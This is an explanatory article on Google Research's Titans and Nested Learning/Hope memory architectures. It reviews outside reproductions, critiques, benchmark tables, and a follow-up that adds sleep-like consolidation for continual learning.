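### What outside researchers found

Behrouz and colleagues wrote that they intended to release their code soon. Ten months later they had not, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own version for *Titans Revisited*. The original paper didn't make clear whether predictions should come from every chunk or only the last, whether the memory-as-a-context block could be stacked in layers, or how many attention heads and layers the models had, so they had to settle these points themselves. The original paper also hadn't isolated how much of the benefit came from updating the memory at test time.

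The team at Sapienza University of Rome mainly tested memory as a context, on three tasks. Titans roughly matched a standard model at filling in hidden words in news articles, with 5.5% accuracy against 5.6% and a slightly better F1 score, which balances precision and recall. At predicting the next film a person would rate, it scored 0.437 on a ranking measure, just below the specialised baseline's 0.445, but only 0.342 without the memory. The memory alone narrowly beat two baselines at forecasting the temperatures of electrical transformers in a power grid, but did not match the error reported in the original paper.

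These results suggest that the memory recovers much of what a model loses when it reads text in small chunks. They provide little evidence about very long contexts, since the news sequences had at most 512 tokens and the chunks usually had 32 to 128.

Di Nepi and colleagues also tested continual learning directly. They trained a model on 30% of the news articles, froze everything except the neural memory, and let the memory keep learning on new text. Over 50 passes, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that it slowly declined. They concluded that memory updates alone were "insufficient for meaningful test-time learning". They suggest that one reason may be that the frozen matrices keep producing the same kinds of keys and values while the memory changes, which limits what the memory can learn. The models were small and weak, so a larger one might do better, but the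 original experiments don't show that it would.

Other researchers doubt that such memories work by storing and retrieving information. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) studied two related designs. They reversed the memory's updates, so that each step made its loss worse, and retrained the model. A language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Using keys in place of queries did no harm either. They also showed mathematically that the updates amount to an elaborate form of linear attention, which mixes information from earlier tokens without looking anything up.

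Liu and colleagues expect this analysis to extend to Titans, but could not test it because no implementation was available. The algebra probably carries over, since Titans meets its assumptions, but the result with reversed updates may not. Both designs they tested use a loss whose gradient at the memory's output does not depend on what the memory already holds, so the rest of the model can compensate for a change of sign. Titans uses squared error, whose gradient does depend on what the memory holds. In the worked example, reversed updates would take the memory to −0.4 and then −1.04, further from the right answer of 2 each time.

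There is more agreement that retrieval is a weak point. Li and colleagues note that the memory is trained to respond to keys but is then given queries, which may look quite different, and they add a step that maps queries onto earlier keys. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a very small test in which a Titans memory stored all the facts it was given, between 10 and 50, but returned at most 40% of them in response to free-form questions. The paper promotes a rival method, so its result is weak evidence by itself.

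### Whether the memory lasts

The December 2025 blog post says Titans can "incorporate new, specific details into its core knowledge instantly", and The Decoder's *Google outlines MIRAS and Titans, a possible path toward continuously learning AI* described the work similarly. *ATLAS*, from the same research group, says more carefully that the memory stores information without updating the model's core learned parameters, and that typically "no persistent learning or skill acquisition carries over" to a new, independent context once the memory is cleared. Behrouz and colleagues therefore prefer the term "test time memorization" to "test time training".

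Titans learns in a limited sense within one long input, because reading page 1 changes weights that affect how the model handles page 500. But the next input starts from the original memory, so by Hou and colleagues' standard this is closer to in-context learning than to continual learning. To a user, it would resemble a much longer context window with imperfect recall.

The equations don't require a reset, so a developer could save the memory's weights at the end of a session and load them at the start of the next. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) cites a robot-control system that updated itself from a video stream and improved much more when it was not reset. But Titans would have to fit months of experience into a memory of fixed size. If α averaged 0.001 per token, old content would shrink to 37% of its strength after 1,000 tokens and to less than 0.01% after 10,000,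 unless later text reinforced it. A lower α would preserve more, but new material would still overwrite old material that used the same weights. When The Cognitive Revolution's host asked whether such a memory could learn whole new domains, Behrouz replied that updating it over a long period would run into catastrophic forgetting.

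## Nested Learning and Hope: parts that learn at different speeds

In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues propose dividing a model's work among parts that change at different speeds, so that new material doesn't overwrite old. Fast parts adapt to the text at hand, while slow parts keep what the model learned over longer stretches. They built a model called Hope to test this.

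### One set of learning problems

Engineers usually treat a model's architecture and its training algorithm as separate choices. Nested Learning describes both as one collection of learning problems, each with its own data, loss and weights. It orders the problems by update frequency, which is how many times a component changes per unit of time. In linear attention, for example, the stored matrix changes with every token, while the matrices that produce keys and values change once per training step. If each step covers one sequence of 1,000 tokens, the stored matrix updates 1,000 times as often. Titans has two levels, its inner and outer loops, but Nested Learning allows any number.

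A transformer's parts update at only the two extremes of frequency. Attention computes a new result for every token, so Behrouz and colleagues give it an infinite frequency. The feedforward blocks, which follow attention in each layer and hold much of what the model learned in training, have a frequency of zero once training ends. Because no part updates at a speed in between, the feedforward blocks never store anything from the prompt.

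This is the basis of the comparison with anterograde amnesia, in which the context window corresponds to the patient's immediate present and the end of pre-training to the onset of the condition. Behrouz and colleagues distinguish two ways a healthy brain makes memories last. Online consolidation stabilises a fresh memory during or soon after learning, while the person is awake. Offline consolidation happens later, through replay during sleep. They model only the online kind, though they call the offline stage "equally, or even more, crucial".

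The training algorithm also fits this description. Backpropagation teaches each layer to associate its inputs with the errors in its outputs, which makes the layer an associative memory. Momentum is another associative memory. It stores past gradients, but at the usual decay rate of 0.9, the last 43 make up about 99% of it. After long training on a new task, the optimiser therefore has almost no record of the directions that older tasks depended on. Gradient projection needs that record. Behrouz and colleagues built an optimiser called M3 with a second momentum that updates less often. It reached a lower loss than the standard optimisers AdamW and Muon on image models of 24 and 86 million weights, but it ran more slowly than Muon and may be hard to scale.

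### A memory that sets its own targets

In Titans, the matrices that turn a token into a key and a value stop changing after ordinary training. Hope's first part, self-modifying Titans, replaces them with small networks that keep learning as the model reads. One memory stores content, and four others produce the keys, the values, the learning rate η and the retention rate α. Only the matrix that produces queries stays fixed. Unlike in the Titans equations, η here is the step size and α is the fraction of old memory to keep.

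Each memory M also produces its own target by passing the value v through itself, so that v̂ = M(v). For a memory that is a single matrix, the update is:

M_t = M_(t−1) · (α_t I − η_t k_t k_tᵀ) − η_t ∇ℓ

Here I is the identity matrix and ℓ is half the squared distance between M(k) and v̂. The last term is an ordinary gradient step. The bracket keeps a fraction α of the old memory and removes an extra amount in the direction of the current key. This lets new content replace old content stored under the same key with less effect on the rest of the memory.

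Because a memory helps set its own target, its errors can compound. For example, a memory might be a single number, M, with α = 0.9, η = 0.5, a key of 1 and a value of 3. Its target is 3M, so the gradient is M − 3M = −2M. The update gives (0.9 − 0.5)M + 0.5 × 2M = 1.4M. If α, η, the key and the value stayed the same for 20 tokens, the memory would grow more than 800-fold.

### A chain of blocks on different schedules

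Self-modifying Titans has an elaborate learning rule but little capacity. Hope's second part, the continuum memory system, has a simple rule and much more capacity. It replaces a transformer's single feedforward block with a chain of blocks, each of which takes the previous block's output as its input. Block number i has weights θ_i and an update interval of C_i steps. The model adds up the gradients for that block as it reads, then applies them together at the end of the interval:

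θ_i ← θ_i − Σ η_t ∇L(θ_i; x_t), summed over the last C_i steps

At all other steps, θ_i stays the same. For a language model, L is the usual next-token loss. An ordinary transformer is the special case with one block that never updates.

Suppose three blocks update every 1, 16 and 256 chunks of text. Over 1,024 chunks they make 1,024, 64 and 4 updates. If the first chunk of a manual defines an abbreviation, the fast block learns it immediately, but its next 14 updates may overwrite it. The middle block makes its first update at chunk 16, using the gradients from all 16 chunks, including the one with the definition. The slow block makes its first update at chunk 256, using the gradients from all 256. A slower block may therefore hold the definition after the fast block has lost it, and the model can still use it because every token passes through all three blocks.

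The fast block may also recover the knowledge it lost. In one version of the design, each fast block periodically restarts from an initial state that a slower level has learned. Backpropagation can put the lost knowledge into that initial state. Behrouz and colleagues describe this process as a loop through time.

How much of the definition would survive is uncertain. It appears in only one of the 16 chunks used for the middle block's first update and one of the 256 used for the slow block's, so a detail mentioned once may leave little trace. All three blocks in this example also update together at chunks 256, 512, 768 and 1,024. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, a follow-up from Google Research and Cornell University, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that catastrophic forgetting can occur when the update periods match.

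The blocks in such a chain can start as copies of a trained transformer's feedforward blocks, so a developer doesn't have to train the chain from scratch. The blocks' learning rates then determine how far their weights move from the original values.

### Tests of continual learning

The continual-learning experiments used this shortcut in a variant called Hope-Attention, which keeps the transformer's attention and changes only its feedforward blocks. The experiments therefore test the continuum memory system but not self-modifying Titans. The paper presents the results as charts, without exact scores in the text.

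The most direct test of forgetting used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were not in the model's pre-training data. The model received material in its context for translating them, then translated phrases into English. It learned and was tested on each language separately in one condition, and learned both in sequence before either test in the other. The drop in translation score from the first condition to the second measured forgetting.

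With ordinary in-context learning, the score fell almost to what the model could do from pre-training alone. Hope variants with one, two and three extra memory levels did progressively better, and the three-level version nearly matched what in-context learning had achieved on one language at a time. This is good evidence that the chain reduces interference across two languages, but a deployed system would have to learn hundreds of things in sequence.

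In class-incremental learning, a model learns new categories over time and must eventually choose among all of them. Behrouz and colleagues used the datasets CLINC (150 kinds of request to a digital assistant), Banking (77 kinds of customer query) and DBpedia (70 Wikipedia topics). They adapted Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion weights and trained them on a further 15 billion tokens.

Hope had the highest accuracy on all three datasets, ahead of in-context learning in a Llama model with the same extra training; elastic weight consolidation, a regularisation method DeepMind published in 2017; and InCA, which adds an external learner. Accuracy measures forgetting only indirectly, because a model can score badly by forgetting old categories or by failing to learn new ones.

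**Questions on new documents.** The model answered 200 questions about long fictional patient records in LongHealth, and others about full research papers in QASPER. In a third task, it had to find several planted facts. Hope outperformed ordinary in-context learning and DuoAttention, a more efficient form of attention. Performance improved with more memory levels but fell when the slowest block updated more often, as one would expect if that block holds the most lasting memories. These tasks measure how well a model uses documents it has just read, not whether it has lost anything it knew before.

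### Long texts and language modelling

For the long-context tests, Behrouz and colleagues trained models from scratch on about 50 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of planted items each model found in texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Task | Transformer | Hope-Attention | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passkey | 79.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One number | 94.2 | 94.4 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
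| One long identifier | 40.8 | 42.4 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| Several keys | 61.4 | 60.8 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| Several queries | 29.8 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 14.2 |
| Several values | 21.5 | 24.8 | 8.2 | 11.4 |

Hope improves on Titans, but the transformer beats Hope on every task except the passkey, including at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Hope-Attention, which adds the continuum memory system to a transformer, performs much like the transformer alone outside the passkey task. Across all 18 combinations of task and length, it scores higher in 11, ties in one and scores lower in six, mostly by small margins. The chart in Behrouz and Mirrokni's blog post compares Hope with Titans, TTT and Mamba2 on tests of this kind but leaves out the transformer, so people who read only the post would get too favourable an impression of Hope.

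On BABILong, Hope maintained its performance up to 10 million tokens, while Titans and another small model, ARMT, declined sharply after 1 million. As in the earlier Titans experiment, the small models were fine-tuned for the benchmark. Behrouz and colleagues say that all of them, including Hope, can do much worse without fine-tuning.

Hope's advantage is more consistent in ordinary language modelling:

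| Model | Perplexity, 760 million weights | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Perplexity, 1.3 billion weights | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ | 24.18 | 50.1 | 17.92 | 53.4 |
| Samba (hybrid) | 21.07 | 51.5 | 16.15 | 54.5 |
| Titans | 20.08 | 51.7 | 15.60 | 56.8 |
| Hope | 18.68 | 52.3 | 14.39 | 58.0 |

The smaller models were trained on 30 billion tokens and the larger ones on 100 billion. The perplexities are for WikiText. The models were trained on one mixed dataset and were then given a fixed set of tests, so the scores don't measure forgetting.

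Removing or freezing parts of Hope shows how much each contributes. The full model had an average perplexity of 12.24 over two text collections. Without the continuum memory system, this rose to 13.04. When the part that produces values was frozen after training, perplexity rose to 13.90, the largest increase from any change, and reasoning accuracy fell from 58.1% to 55.1%. Self-modification seems to matter at least as much as the continuum memory system for language modelling.

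Hope still loses some detail through compression. On six tests of recalling information from a given text, it averaged 40.4%, compared with 38.3% for Titans and 47.2% for the transformer. It did better on tasks that require tracking a changing state. One such task, parity, is to determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Hope scored 100% on two sets of strings, while the transformer scored 46.4% on one and zero on the other. Older recurrent networks can do this too, but Hope's training runs in parallel, which makes it easier to scale up.

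### From avoiding forgetting to postponing it

According to the blog post, the goal of Nested Learning is to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues are more cautious in the paper's conclusion, where they report "promising results" on the tasks tested and say that forgetting is not solved in general. They regard forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some old information to make room for new information. If that is right, no update schedule can completely prevent forgetting in a network of fixed size.

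*Language Models Need Sleep* goes further and says that Hope's online consolidation only postpones forgetting. Knowledge moves to slower blocks but takes up as much capacity as before. The process also favours memories the model keeps retrieving, and it draws only on the current context, so it misses how new knowledge relates to old.

The follow-up therefore adds the offline stage, much as Hassabis had suggested AI might need something like sleep. The model stops taking in new data and consolidates in four steps:

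1. The software computes the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
2. It activates a small set of new weights in the next slower block.
3. It trains only those new weights, so that the model with the update imitates the model as it was before.
4. It applies the update and clears any extra weights the fast block had gained in earlier rounds of sleep.

The new weights preserve what the update would otherwise erase, and the older weights in the slow block do not change. In a second stage, called "dreaming", the model writes synthetic examples about recent material, trains temporary copies of itself on them, and learns to produce the kinds of examples that improve a copy's performance. Unlike Anthropic's feature of the same name, dreaming changes the model's weights.

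In one test, a model studied 200 passages and then answered 974 questions about them without seeing the text again. It got 46.2% right, compared with 31.9% before studying, 32.0% after plain fine-tuning and 43.2% with SEAL, an earlier method that also trains on material the model writes itself. Without dreaming, the score was 36.2%, so most of the gain came from dreaming rather than consolidation. The test did not measure whether the model lost old facts.

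The follow-up also repeated the language test with more baselines. Supervised fine-tuning and Cartridges, a method that compresses a text for reuse, each did worse than in-context learning on at least one language. Hope with three consolidation stages scored nearly as well as it had on each language alone. In the class-incremental tests, Hope with consolidation beat the original Hope.

Growth in capacity is central to this approach. The software can include the extra weights from the start and mask them until a sleep stage uses them, but a model that ran for years would eventually use up this reserve unless developers enlarged it or accepted some forgetting. Sleep also takes computation, and plain fine-tuning is four times as efficient for the same number of training steps. On three mathematics tests, however, fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same scores.

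### Reproductions and outside tests

Hope has no official code or weights, according to *HOPE*, smallhours19's page for an unofficial reproduction. The reproduction has 30.6 million weights, about one-fortieth as many as the largest Hope model that Google Research trained from scratch. It trained on 0.3 billion bytes of web text in about seven hours on a single graphics processor. It could recall planted text from up to 6,600 bytes back, although it had trained on sequences of only 2,048 bytes.

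The reproduction shows that the published equations can produce a working model, but smallhours19 had to make choices that the paper leaves open and add stabilising measures it does not mention. The project provides little evidence about long-term memory. Its blocks update every one, two or four chunks of 512 bytes, so even the slowest block updates once per training sequence, and the published results include no continual-learning test.

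Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also had trouble with stability when they applied the self-modifying part to images in *VisionHOPE*. They traced the problem to the feedback described above, in which memories help to produce their own updates. Their fix limits the step size according to how far the key and value differ and how much old memory the model keeps. In the one-number example, this limit would cut the learning rate from 0.5 to about 0.05, so each update would multiply the memory by 0.95 instead of 1.4. When they removed the limit, training broke down early.

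With the cap, a version with 22 million weights classified 82.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 81.7% when the parts that produce keys, values, learning rates and retention stayed fixed within each image. This is some independent evidence that the self-modifying part helps, though the gain is small. Peng and colleagues restart the memories from the same learned values for every image, so their results don't show whether Hope can retain what it learns.

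Hope also remains untested at the scale of a leading commercial model. The largest version Google Research trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, and its other experiments adapted open models, including Meta's Llama, with up to 8 billion. Behrouz and Mirrokni call Hope a proof of concept. That Google Research published it is not evidence that Gemini uses it.
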